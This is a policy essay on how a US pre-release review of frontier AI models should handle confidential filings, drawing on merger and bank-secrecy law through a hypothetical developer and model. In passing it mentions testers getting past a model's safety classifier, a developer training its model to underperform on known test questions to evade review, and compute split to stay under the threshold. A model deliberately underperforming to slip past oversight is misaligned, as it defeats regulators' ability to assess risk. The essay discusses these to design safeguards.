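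Release by default still seems right for hosted models, because officials could restrict one later if they had the legal power. The law should pause the review period while a developer owes information, as the HSR Act does, and extend it by up to 14 days if the developer substantially changes the model near the end. An urgent repair to a model already on the market should not start another review period.

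For published weights above the capability threshold, the agency should also be able to ask a judge for one extension of up to 30 days. It would have to show which important test was unfinished and why the agency could not have finished that test sooner.

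## Who may see the filing

Tarnbrook's filing for Heron 3 gives the launch dates and describes both an unrepaired weakness and an internal dispute about delaying the release. Competitors would want the dates, and hackers would want details of the weakness. Merger law and bank supervision both keep material like this from the public. Merger law restricts the officials who receive a filing but leaves the companies free to talk about it. The banking rules also restrict the bank, which usually needs permission to publish what its examiners have told it.

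### Merger filings

One short subsection of the HSR Act, 15 U.S.C. 18a(h), keeps merger filings confidential. It exempts everything a company files from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Officials may make the material public only if it is relevant to an administrative or court proceeding, but they may give it to either house of Congress or an authorised committee.

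The Senate's bill would have let anyone request a merger filing under FOIA, according to the federal appeals court opinion *Mattox v. Federal Trade Commission* (Higginbotham, 1985). The final compromise used the House's version, which set stricter limits on disclosure. Companies were nervous about FOIA at the time. In the month the Act passed, *Protecting Information Filed With Government Agencies From Disclosure To Third Parties*, by the lawyer Wachtell (1976), advised them on how to keep competitors from using FOIA to get their secrets.

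Even the existence of a filing is secret, because the companies may not have announced their deal. In *HSR Pre-merger Filings*, FTC lawyer Shaffer (2018) told an enquirer that, apart from early termination notices, staff could not say whether anyone had filed.

Once a case reaches court, parts of a filing may become public. Under the policy in the FTC's *Confidentiality of HSR Information* (1980), staff give the company 10 days' notice, whenever possible, before putting its material on the public record. If the agency needs an emergency order sooner than that, staff ask the judge to read the material privately until the company has had time to request protection.

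The subsection doesn't restrict the companies, which can announce the deal, tell investors about a second request, or give their own filing to another regulator.

### What a bank may not reveal

Bank regulators use the term confidential supervisory information (CSI) for information they create or obtain through supervision. The OCC's current rule covers examination reports, supervisory letters and information about enforcement, according to the OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026). All of it is the OCC's property, including the copies in a bank's files. When its business requires it, a bank may show CSI to its directors, employees, lawyers and auditors, and in some cases to consultants. The bank needs the OCC's approval before showing it to almost anyone else. The Federal Reserve has a similar rule, which it relaxed in July 2020 to let banks share CSI with all their affiliates and with service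 providers (Regulatory Report).

The OCC (2026) gives two main reasons for secrecy. First, bad news from an examination could drive away customers and investors, or even start a bank run. Second, if examiners and bankers expected publicity, examiners would criticise less and bankers would reveal less. The danger of a run hardly applies to AI, because a model doesn't stop working when its customers read a bad report about it. The concern about candour does apply, since testers learn more from a developer that talks to them freely.

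FOIA exemption 8 protects information in or related to reports on the examination, operation or condition of financial institutions. It covers a whole category of records, so an agency does not have to show that each page contains a trade secret. Exemption 5, which covers privileged government memos, also protects some of what examiners write.

### When someone sues the bank

FOIA governs public requests, but a party to a lawsuit can also use a subpoena. Courts have therefore developed the bank examination privilege. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *In re Subpoena Served Upon Comptroller of Currency* (1992), in which shareholders suing a bank holding company had subpoenaed examination reports from the OCC and the Federal Reserve. In a passage quoted by K&L Gates, the court described bank supervision as "relatively informal and more or less continuous", and it reasoned that communication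 between banks and examiners has to work the same way.

The bank examination privilege protects examiners' opinions, recommendations and deliberations, but not facts. Every federal circuit now recognises it, according to *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended*, but a litigant can overcome it by showing good cause. Suppose an examiner writes that 40 of 200 loans had no property valuation and that the managers are complacent. A litigant could probably get the loan figures, but would need to show good cause to see the remark about the managers.

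In 1993 the D.C. Circuit added that a judge may not rely only on an agency's own rules on confidential supervisory information to decide whether a document is privileged. Even if it is, the judge must weigh factors including how relevant the document is, whether the same evidence exists elsewhere, and whether disclosure would make officials timid in future. A regulator can therefore stop a bank from disclosing a document more easily than it can withhold one from a court.

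The privilege belongs to the regulator, so the bank cannot waive it. In a 1997 letter, the OCC explained that it had told a bank's lawyers not to produce 12 years of examination reports, even for a judge to inspect privately.

A company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider normally loses the right to withhold it from opponents in court. A federal statute, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), makes an exception for banks. A bank may give privileged material to a federal, state or foreign bank supervisor during supervision and still withhold it from everyone else. The federal supervisors say they can also demand such material, while the legal memorandum *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that they cannot.

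An AI law should copy the exception. Tarnbrook's memo recommending release might include a lawyer's view of the company's liability. Without the exception, Tarnbrook would have good reason to remove that part or write less down.

### The 2026 proposals to loosen the bank rules

Two of the three federal bank regulators now propose to relax their rules on confidential information. The FDIC published its plan on 30 June 2026, its first major revision in about three decades (Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026)). The OCC followed in August and invited comments until 5 October.

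According to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), both proposals would let banks share CSI, without case-by-case approval, with affiliates, service providers, candidates for senior jobs and a few possible merger partners. Most recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The OCC would also let banks give CSI to trade associations for lobbying or for anonymised statistics.

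A bank buying another bank needs to know whether examiners have found serious problems there, but the current OCC rule does not specifically let the seller tell it. The OCC concedes this gives banks an incentive to get around the rule. It also thinks the rule's mention of criminal penalties has deterred banks from even asking for permission. It would remove that mention, though it could still refer an extreme case to prosecutors.

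The OCC would also clarify that when a bank sends it a copy of a document written for the bank's own use, such as a business plan, only the OCC's copy is CSI. Simpson Thacher doubts that this resolves harder cases, such as an internal memo that discusses a regulatory problem. An AI law would need a similar provision. If everything officials obtained became government property, Tarnbrook might need permission to publish its own test results because it had included them in its filing.

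### How the states tried to get merger filings

State attorneys general can sue to stop a merger under federal law, but the HSR Act gives them no right to see the filing. In 1984 the attorney general of Texas asked the FTC for the merger papers of Chevron and Gulf, and promised to keep them confidential. Four other states asked for papers on Texaco's purchase of Getty Oil. FTC lawyers had sometimes shared such material with states, while the Justice Department had always refused. The FTC's commissioners voted three to two that the Act did not allow sharing the papers with states, and the states sued.

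Both courts had to decide whether a state official who promises secrecy is part of the "public". In the Texas case, Higginbotham ruled for the FTC because Congress had written exceptions for legal proceedings and for itself, which suggested that it wanted no others. He also thought Congress might have wanted two federal agencies to control the review of nationally important mergers. Texas was considering challenging a deal that the FTC had tentatively approved.

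A trial judge in Connecticut had sided with the other four states, but Oakes (1985) reversed that decision in *Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission*. He found the wording unclear and relied mainly on the Act's purpose of quick federal review. He doubted that Congress wanted "the staffs of fifty state attorneys general sitting as oversight committees".

There was little evidence of what Congress had intended. Peter Rodino, one of the Act's sponsors, told the House in 1976 that agencies could not choose to release merger data to "anyone". Years later he wrote that, as he remembered it, Congress had never considered whether states could see the filings. Under a different law, the FTC may share other confidential business information with a state that certifies it will keep the material secret.

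In 1987 most states adopted a compact that encouraged companies to send them copies of federal filings, and revised it in 1994, according to *State Antitrust Merger Enforcement*. In return, participating states were supposed to keep the papers secret, request no more than the federal agency had, and observe the federal waiting period. FindLaw's *Hot Topics in Antitrust Review of Transactions* says that in some deals the states took the papers without keeping to those limits.

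Companies can also sign waivers that let states see their filings. They have a reason to, since a state can sue even if federal officials have approved the merger. But waivers take time to negotiate, and the federal investigation is often well advanced before most states see a filing.

In 2024 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, approved the Uniform Antitrust Pre-Merger Notification Act. *Request for introduction of the Uniform Antitrust Pre-merger Notification Act* (McKay, 2025), a proposal to the District of Columbia's council, contains the act's text. Washington and Colorado enacted versions in 2025. A company that makes a federal filing must send the form to an enacting state at the same time if its main office is there or its annual sales there of the products involved are at least 20% of the federal filing threshold. That is about $26.8 million at the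 2026 threshold of $133.9 million.

Suppose a company based elsewhere sells $30 million of the relevant products in the state. It sends only the form, and the attorney general can then request the supporting documents, which the company must provide within seven days. A company based in the state sends the form and the documents together. The model act does not add a waiting period or let the state charge a filing fee, but a company that fails to file can face a fine of up to $10,000 a day.

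The attorney general may not reveal the filing or even the proposed merger, except in a legal proceeding. The attorney general may share the papers with another state only if that state has passed an equivalent law with secrecy rules at least as strict, and the company must get two business days' notice first. This is a good solution to the problem in *Mattox* because it replaces a state's promise of secrecy with a legal duty.

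### Sharing a model filing with other governments

An AI law should name the agencies that may see a filing and state what each may use it for. If Congress copied 18a(h), officials would be unsure whom they could tell, because the 1985 decisions excluded the states but did not settle how much access other federal agencies could have. That gap would be serious, since several agencies already take part in the voluntary reviews. Even the named agencies do not need everything in a filing. CISA, for example, should know about a dangerous software flaw but has little use for knowing how much computing power Tarnbrook used in training. Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, only staff with a specific need to know could read the confidential reports.

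The model merger act offers a sensible approach to state access. Under it, a state would get access if its secrecy rules were as strict as the federal ones, and would normally receive only the AI model's identity, launch dates and form of release. It could request more if it explained why. Access would not let a state extend the federal waiting period, which answers Oakes's concern about delay. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to its confidential reports. California already exempts the reports it receives under SB 53 from its public-records law.

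Congress needs enough detail to check whether officials treat companies fairly. The FRONTIER Act provides for a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, which would not show whether reviewers had delayed one company's model and hurried another's. Committees should therefore be able to inspect individual filings, as they can with mergers. This carries some risk, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a developer would have no remedy if a member read its plans aloud there. Committees do not need model weights or working instructions for an attack, so the law should exclude both.

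Allied governments are harder to include, because American courts cannot easily enforce secrecy abroad. The OCC proposal would let the agency give CSI to a foreign government unless another law forbids it. But it would require banks to get approval before sharing CSI with foreign service providers, partly because confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in other countries.

The simplest way to share a model filing with a foreign agency is a waiver from the developer that names the agency, the model and the purpose. Governments could agree on the secrecy terms in advance so that each waiver takes little time. A company that already lets the UK AI Security Institute test its models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, gives up little by letting British and American testers compare results. Without a waiver, American officials could still warn an ally of an urgent danger, but should leave out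 the developer's secrets.

### What ordinary trade-secret protection leaves exposed

Developers in the current federal review have no equivalent of 18a(h). The president cannot create one by executive order, because FOIA exemption 3 protects only records that another statute exempts. A court decision quoted in a Department of Justice guide to FOIA requires that statute to exempt them "on its face". The government can withhold properly classified material, such as the NSA's secret benchmarks, under exemption 1, but sharing a company's launch plan with an official does not make it a national security secret.

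The developer would have to rely mainly on exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. Under a 2019 Supreme Court decision, commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government with an assurance of privacy. The exemption would probably cover Tarnbrook's launch dates, compute figures and internal memo.

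The government's own findings have less protection from disclosure. Suppose federal testers get past Heron 3's classifier in 12 of 80 long sessions. Tarnbrook did not supply that figure, so exemption 4 may not cover it unless it would reveal something that Tarnbrook did supply. Exemption 5 protects advice that officials give before a decision, but usually not plain facts. A result that would be very useful to a competitor or an attacker could therefore have little protection.

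Exemption 4 can also fail if the company has shared the information carelessly. If Tarnbrook told customers to expect a June launch without asking them to keep it secret, it would have trouble calling the date confidential. Agencies must also release any part of a record that no exemption covers, so a heavily redacted filing might still reveal that Heron 3 exists. Merger staff avoid this problem by refusing to confirm that any filing exists.

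AI reviewers could not count on the bank examination privilege in a lawsuit either. Courts based that privilege on the continuous, informal relationship between banks and their examiners, and a developer might deal with reviewers only a few times a year. A statute should therefore exempt the filing and the government's test records from FOIA. It should also set out when a court may order their disclosure, since people harmed by a model may have a strong claim to see what officials knew about it.

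### Weights, test results, flaws and dates

Secrecy rules do little to protect weights, because a thief will ignore them. A better precedent is the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), which covers especially sensitive material such as network diagrams and the results of simulated break-ins. A bank can identify such material to its examiners, who then consider reading it at the bank or on the bank's own systems, or accepting a redacted version. The agencies have also promised that once they have good reason to believe supervisory information was materially compromised and have identified the affected banks, they will tell those banks within 72 hours. This shift towards access that the firm controls followed security breaches at the agencies, and SIFMA, a securities industry group, describes it in *For Examiner Eyes Only*.

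The same approach suits Heron 3, which reviewers could normally test on Tarnbrook's computers. If they did need a copy of the weights, only a named team should be able to use it. U.S. Senator Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would limit what researchers using the NSA's test environment may publish, to protect classified and proprietary information. Those researchers need to use a model but not to copy it.

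Most of Tarnbrook's own test results need protection only until launch, when state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments anyway. Detailed records of successful attacks should stay secret for longer, because the same methods may work on the next model.

The law should treat security flaws in a developer's own system differently from flaws its model finds in other companies' software. Tarnbrook is responsible for repairing the weakness in Heron 3's classifier, so few people outside the review need to know about it. But if Heron 3 finds a flaw in another company's database software during a test, the software's maker needs to know before attackers do. A law copied from 18a(h) might stop officials from telling the maker. Executive Order 14409 set up a clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and distribute repairs (Federal Register). The law should let officials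 report the flaw to both the maker and the clearinghouse, without naming the model that found it.

Launch dates need strict secrecy for a short time, until the launch makes them public. A competitor that knew Tarnbrook planned to release Heron 3 to partners on 4 May might cut its own testing short to release a model on 1 May. Investors could also use advance knowledge to trade unfairly.

The OCC and FDIC propose to allow the release of confidential supervisory information after 25 years. The OCC explains that by then most of the people involved will have left and the information will reveal little about the bank's present condition. AI models become outdated much faster. Two years of confidentiality after a model's release would probably be enough for most of a filing, with exceptions for attack methods that still work and for dangerous biological information.

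### May a developer advertise the government's findings?

Executive Order 14409 calls for nondisclosure terms but does not specify whether they should restrict officials, developers or both. A bank-style rule would stop Tarnbrook from discussing the government's findings without permission. Without such a rule, Tarnbrook could quote the findings selectively, advertising that federal testers had confirmed its low failure rate in ordinary sessions but leaving out the much worse result in long ones. Customers might also mistake a completed review for official approval, and testers might write more cautiously if they expected to see their words in an advertisement.

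But restricting what the developer may say would also protect officials from criticism. Anthropic could publicly dispute the reasons for the June restrictions on Fable 5, and outsiders could weigh its account against the government's. Under a bank-style rule, Anthropic might have needed permission from the same officials it was criticising. A general ban on discussing findings would also raise First Amendment problems. The OCC now thinks its rule has put too much weight on secrecy and made it harder for the public to hold the agency accountable.

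The merger rule is the better starting point. A developer should be free to reveal its own filing, the existence of a review and the government's findings, but not classified tests. It should wait until a flaw is repaired, or for a fixed period such as 90 days, before explaining how to exploit it. If it uses the findings in advertising, it should also publish the agency's full summary, which officials would write without exploitable details. It should not call the end of a waiting period an approval, because officials may have run out of time.

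The agency needs a limited right of reply. Under 18a(h), the FTC generally cannot release a company's filing just to correct a misleading press statement. An AI reviewer should be able to publish its summary of the findings if a developer misrepresents them.

### Who may see what

The table shows how these rules would apply to a filing like Tarnbrook's. The entries for state access hold if the state's secrecy rules are equally strict, and those for allied access hold if the developer has given a waiver, unless otherwise noted.

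| Information | Federal officials | States | Congress | Allied governments | Developer and public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Named testers, normally on the developer's computers | No | No | Test access only, with no copy | Developer decides whether to publish |
| Launch dates and form of release | Reviewers and agencies preparing for the launch | Yes | Committees, on request | Yes | Developer at any time; agency after launch |
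| Developer's test results and internal documents | Reviewers, and others with a specific need | On a reasoned request | Committees, on request | Yes, for the purpose in the waiver | Developer at any time; agency normally two years after release |
| Government's findings | Reviewers, and others with a specific need | On a reasoned request | Committees, on request | Yes, except classified tests | Developer may reveal them, with the full summary in any advertising; agency may publish the summary to correct a false account |
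| Unrepaired flaws in the model | Reviewers and CISA | Only a warning, if state systems are at risk | General description only | Yes; an urgent warning needs no waiver | Method stays secret until repair or for 90 days |
| Flaws the model finds in other software | Reviewers and the clearinghouse | Warning, if they use the software | General description only | Warning, without a waiver | Software's maker at once; public after repair or 90 days |

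## What secrecy costs

Tarnbrook has good reason to want its filing to stay secret, but it needs public rules so that it can tell which models the law covers, when the waiting period starts and what can extend it. Merger filings are confidential, but anyone can look up the thresholds, the form and the deadlines. Every year the FTC and DOJ also report how many deals companies filed, how many drew second requests and how many waiting periods ended early. Similarly, in bank supervision, a bank's own CAMELS rating is secret, but the rating criteria and most of the examiners' manuals are public.

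The federal framework of 2026 for reviewing AI models keeps the rules from the public as well.

### A rulebook that few people have read

Mitchell reported that when officials presented the final text to invited companies in August, they did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even those companies are largely relying on memory. Companies outside the meetings know less. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that firms working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model, and that some feared customers would move to closed models that looked "government-approved".

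On 4 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards within 30 days, in an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary. Their letter contains nine requests (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Among other things, the senators asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and how officials record the changes they tell a developer to make. Without a record, nobody can review those instructions later. The senators also warned that customers who cannot predict when Washington will restrict an American model may choose a Chinese one.

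A month later, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other groups accept that the government may have to withhold some parts, but they want the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly because Congress is trying to write a law on the same subject.

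De Mooy would limit classification to technical findings, "not the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". That limit is right for the process as a whole but would go too far for a single unannounced model, because competitors who learned of the model's review would know that a launch was near.

### The government's reasons

The government gave its fullest explanation in response to a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under FOIA in August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied for itself and three other agencies. It withheld all 30 records it found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

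Most of the withheld records, 28 in all, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a model. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists. Its case for withholding these messages is good, because a published list would also tell hackers which organisations hold a powerful unreleased model. Another record is a draft executive order from May that discusses legal authority. FOIA often protects drafts and legal advice of this kind.

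The government's case looks weaker for the last record, the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government relies partly on exemption 1, which covers classified material, and says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But a White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified, and Trump's order does not provide for classifying it, as Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues.

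The government also relies on exemption 5, which protects internal advice and presidential communications. Courts have generally not let agencies use the protection for advice to withhold rules they have adopted and apply, but the protection for presidential communications can cover final documents. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by early November.

Some secrecy about testing is sensible, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. Knowing when the 30 days begin or who can end them would give it no such advantage. The government says it cannot separate out any part of the seven pages for release, which is hard to believe if they contain these timing rules.

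A columnist at Semafor took the milder view that there is not yet much to hide. If so, publication would be embarrassing but not dangerous, and Congress could learn what the agencies still lack.

### Secrets that somebody steals

Even when secrecy is justified, it requires the government to store valuable material safely. In February 2025 the OCC discovered that an intruder had been using an administrative account to get into its staff's email. In April it told Congress that the breach was a major incident, because the messages included highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. Bloomberg reported that the hackers had been able to read about 150,000 messages from the email accounts of about 100 officials for more than a year. JPMorgan Chase and BNY, two of the largest American banks, then stopped sending the OCC some information electronically.

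The weak point was ordinary email. A reviewer's message to a colleague summarising Heron 3's classifier problem needs as much protection as Tarnbrook's original filing. The Treasury, one of the agencies leading the AI review, had discovered a breach of its own in December 2024.

Bank regulators now consider reading the most sensitive files on a bank's own premises or systems instead of taking copies. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (July 2026) proposed further safeguards from the banks' side. The bank's system would record every view. If a regulator needed a copy, the regulator and the bank would first agree in writing where to store it, who could open it, how long to keep it and how to destroy it. Summaries or samples would replace complete files where possible.

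But a reviewer who can read documents and not copy them depends on the company. A bank that logs every view can see what its examiners suspect. Examiners also find it harder to compare several banks, or to prove later what a document said. SIFMA would restrict some material further, to an oral briefing, and would keep the most sensitive results of simulated break-ins inside the bank. Those results are among the best evidence of whether a bank's defences work, so a regulator should insist on seeing them, even if only at the bank.

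Officials testing Heron 3 on Tarnbrook's computers would have a similar problem, because Tarnbrook could record their questions and train its next model on them. The law should forbid that, but a breach would be hard to detect. This is a further reason to run the most secret tests on a government machine. Officials should also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each document they read, so that Tarnbrook would have to produce the same version in a dispute.

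Deleting old files limits what a thief can take. An agency that receives 20 filings a year and keeps them all will hold 200 after ten years. If it deletes each one two years after release, it will hold roughly 40, plus those for models still waiting to launch. But deletion destroys evidence, and an AI agency with no old files would struggle to defend its questions, as the FTC did in court. The AI agency should keep a short record of each decision and the answers that influenced it, without the attack methods or design details. Federal agencies need authority to destroy records, so the statute should set the schedule.

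### Should the findings be public?

When filings and findings are secret, outsiders cannot easily tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. People have argued about this in banking for decades.

The main argument for keeping bank ratings secret is that publishing them could cause runs. Suppose a regulator announced that a bank's overall rating had dropped from 2 to 4. Businesses with more than the insured limit of $250,000 in their accounts would probably move their money first. To pay them, the bank might have to sell bonds and loans at a loss, which would alarm other depositors. The announcement could cause a failure that the bank would otherwise have avoided.

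Supporters of publication reply that investors and large depositors would judge banks better, and that managers who expected publicity would fix problems sooner. Publication would also expose examiners who saw a problem and did little about it. The public now mostly learns of such cases after a bank collapses, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank.

Bank regulators already publish some results without causing runs. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published stress-test results for 19 large banks and said that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion or so in additional capital. No run followed, and the banks raised most of the money from private investors, though the Treasury had promised to provide any capital that investors would not. Since 1989 the banking agencies have also had to publish their formal enforcement orders, but they may delay one if publicity would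 seriously threaten the bank. This experience supports publishing more than regulators do now, although it does not show that a weak bank would survive the sudden announcement of a bad rating.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* argues for openness by citing bank regulation, where outside auditors can see how regulators define a violation. The comparison is fair for rules but less so for findings, which bank regulators mostly keep confidential.

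Publishing findings about an AI model does not risk starting a bank run, so an AI reviewer can be more open than a bank supervisor, and delaying publication would remove most of the remaining risk. If the agency published its findings on Heron 3 two years after release, they would come too late to help customers choose a model, and the officials responsible might have left. But researchers could still check whether the agency had found the important flaws.

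In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links the instruction to concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI had published security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that American businesses could use these findings to avoid unsafe products. He asked that CAISI keep publishing where possible. DeepSeek had already released those models, so the reports on them did not reveal any American developer's launch plans.

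Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, have a right to read agency files that the public cannot see, so one could check whether reviewers had treated two similar models alike. But the Office of the National Cyber Director has no inspector general, because it belongs to the Executive Office of the President. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A statute should therefore put the review in an agency with an inspector general, and require the inspector general to report to Congress as well as to the agency's head.

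Congress can ask harder questions, and it controls the money. However, members usually cannot repeat in public what they learn from a classified annex, so they may know that a review went badly but be unable to explain why they want changes. Every classified report should therefore come with an unclassified summary.

### Profiting from early knowledge

Some people will know about a launch or a restriction before the market does. After Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled, according to the senators' letter. Someone who knew about the order in advance could have made a lot of money.

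The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that members of Congress and federal employees may not trade on information they get through their jobs, but some have done so anyway. Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration, looked up coming drug decisions in the agency's database, made about $3.7 million by trading on them, and went to prison for five years. He had used accounts in other people's names, so his own financial disclosures would not have exposed him. A log of who opened each file would at least give investigators a list of suspects, and authorising few readers is a good way to keep that list short.

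The law is less certain when an official passes on a tip. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out fraud convictions involving advance word of Medicare payment rates, holding that an agency's confidential plans for a regulation were not property under the fraud laws. Tarnbrook's launch date would probably count as property because it belongs to the company, but an official's decision to extend the review might not. An AI statute should forbid trading on either piece of information or passing it to someone who might trade.

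Officials can also have a stake in the decision itself. Criminal law bars most of them from working on matters that affect their finances, but it exempts the president and vice president. Senior bank examiners may not take a job with a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the government. AI reviewers should follow the same rule, and should not own shares in AI developers or in their main suppliers of chips and computing power. These limits would make hiring harder, because many qualified people hold shares in a former employer. Giving new staff a few months to sell would help, provided they worked on other companies' models in the meantime.

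Early access is also valuable. A security firm that receives Heron 3 four weeks before its rivals can improve its products and win customers from them. De Mooy wrote in August that about 100 organisations had access under the federal process, with no published criteria for choosing them. The government could publish the criteria and the number of applicants it accepts and refuses without naming anyone. An inspector general should also check a sample of the refusals, because officials can apply fair criteria unfairly.

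### A yearly report that reveals no filing

De Mooy proposes yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Merger statistics can be detailed because companies report about 2,000 deals a year. With perhaps 20 model filings a year, readers could identify a company from a careless table.

The FDIC keeps the names on its list of troubled banks confidential, but the totals it publishes can help readers guess them. Each quarter it reports the number of banks on the list and their combined assets. In late 2021 the number fell from 46 to 44 while the assets rose by about $120 billion. Readers could infer that a very large bank had joined the list, and few banks are that large.

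The simplest protection is to delay publication. An AI agency could publish its report every 1 September on models released in the previous calendar year. By then, every model would have been public for at least eight months, giving outsiders time to find flaws the reviewers missed. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Developers that filed | 7 |
| Models released after a full filing | 20 |
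| How the waits ended | 11 early, 6 after the full 30 days, 3 after a second stage |
| Length of wait | Median 22 days, longest 58 |
| Waits that ran out before officials finished testing | 2 |
| Models that developers changed because of the review | 5 |
| Serious flaws reviewers found before release | 6 |
| Further serious flaws others found within six months of release | 4 |
| Answers that prompted a second stage | Internal documents in 2 cases, safeguards in 1 |
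| Security of filings | 64 people with access, 1 unauthorised viewing |
| Conflicts of interest | 3 officials stood aside, no cases sent to prosecutors |
| Filings withdrawn with no release, over three years | 4 |

The two rows on serious flaws are the most useful for judging the reviewers, who found six of the ten known flaws. One year's figure would mean little, but a fall from 60% to 30% over several years would be a warning. The agency would have an interest in classifying the flaws it missed as minor, so the inspector general should check its classifications. The row on answers would provide the kind of evidence the FTC lacked in court.

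Withdrawn filings need more care because they concern models the public may never have heard of, so the table gives only a three-year total for them. If only two developers filed in a year, each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn the other's, so the agency should combine years until the totals cover at least five developers.

When the agency restricts a model already in use, customers will notice immediately, so the agency should publish its legal authority and a general reason the same day rather than wait until September.

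De Mooy suggests that if the reports keep failing to appear, the review should lapse unless Congress renews it. That would put pressure on an agency that wanted to keep its powers, but an administration that disliked the review could end it by not publishing them. Congress has sometimes withheld part of a department's travel budget until an overdue report arrived, which would be a safer penalty here.

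## How filers avoid or distort the duty

The agency's yearly report could count only the models that developers had filed, and it would be no more accurate than their filings. The four main ways companies have got around merger filing rules are keeping a deal just below the threshold, structuring it in a form the rules do not cover, taking control before the waiting period ends, and submitting incomplete or altered documents. Banks also shrink their balance sheets for the day on which they report. Most of these methods have close equivalents for AI models, and some would be legal unless Congress drafted the law to cover them.

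### Staying just below the threshold

Wollmann showed that competitors merged more often once they no longer had to file. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), looked for more deliberate avoidance in the drug industry. In a "killer acquisition", a company buys a smaller firm to shut down a drug that might compete with its own. Small drug developers usually have too few sales or assets to meet the size test in merger law. Buying one therefore needs no filing until the price reaches the higher deal threshold, which started at $200 million and is now $535.5 million.

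The study compared deals priced up to 5% below that threshold with deals up to 5% above it. Deals bunched just below the threshold when the buyer and the target were working on overlapping drugs, but there was no clear bunching when their drugs did not overlap. Companies eventually launched 1.8% of the drugs bought just below the threshold, compared with 9.1% of those bought just above it. They dropped 94.6% of the drugs bought just below it and 83.3% of those bought just above.

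Cheaper drugs might simply be less promising, so the economists repeated the comparison around an invented threshold that started at $150 million. They found no significant difference there. The percentages are rough because a band this narrow contains few deals. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason why only buyers with overlapping drugs would cluster below a filing threshold.

Some banks similarly try to stay below $10 billion in assets. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a bank above this threshold faces examinations by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and caps on the card fees it can collect. It also had to run annual stress tests until the 2018 law that raised other bank thresholds ended that requirement for banks of this size. There were many anecdotes about banks staying below the threshold, but no systematic evidence, when *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the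 New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, offered some early support for them.

*Watch What They Do*, by Alvero, Ando and Xiao, provides stronger evidence. According to Columbia Business School's *Avoiding Future Bank Collapse*, the paper used 19 years of bank reports and found that banks clustered just below $10 billion and $50 billion in assets, the act's two thresholds. It found no clustering there before the act, or at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new rules began. Banks slightly above a threshold shrank to get under it, but those far above it did not, because shrinking that much would have cost more than following the rules.

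The researchers used the amount of bunching to estimate what the rules cost banks. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the estimated cost was 0.52% of average annual profit. The estimates were well below what banks had claimed, so even a fairly small cost led some banks to change their size. When regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with smaller steps in 2019, the bunching there declined, and banks began to cluster below $100 billion and $250 billion.

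An AI developer can control its training compute more precisely than a bank can control its assets. It could stop a run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold of 10^26, or split the training into separate runs. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, then trains a "new" model from the first one's weights with another 6 × 10^25. Each run is below the threshold, but the second model has had 1.2 × 10^26 operations of training in total. De Mooy warns that compute can be "structured under a threshold" in this way. The FRONTIER Act would add the operations from later substantial modifications to those from the original run, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

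A company could also train several specialised models, each below the threshold, and connect them. S. 5061 covers a "system combining models", as King & Spalding points out. An AI law should cover such systems and add up compute across affiliated companies, so that two subsidiaries cannot avoid the threshold by each training half a model. The bank evidence is also a reason to keep the first notice short. If crossing a low threshold requires only a few hours of paperwork, a developer has little reason to redesign a training run to avoid it.

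### Changing the form of the deal

Under merger rule 801.90, officials disregard any transaction or "device" that companies use to avoid the HSR Act, and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. HSF Kramer describes enforcement as sporadic and confined to fairly clear cases.

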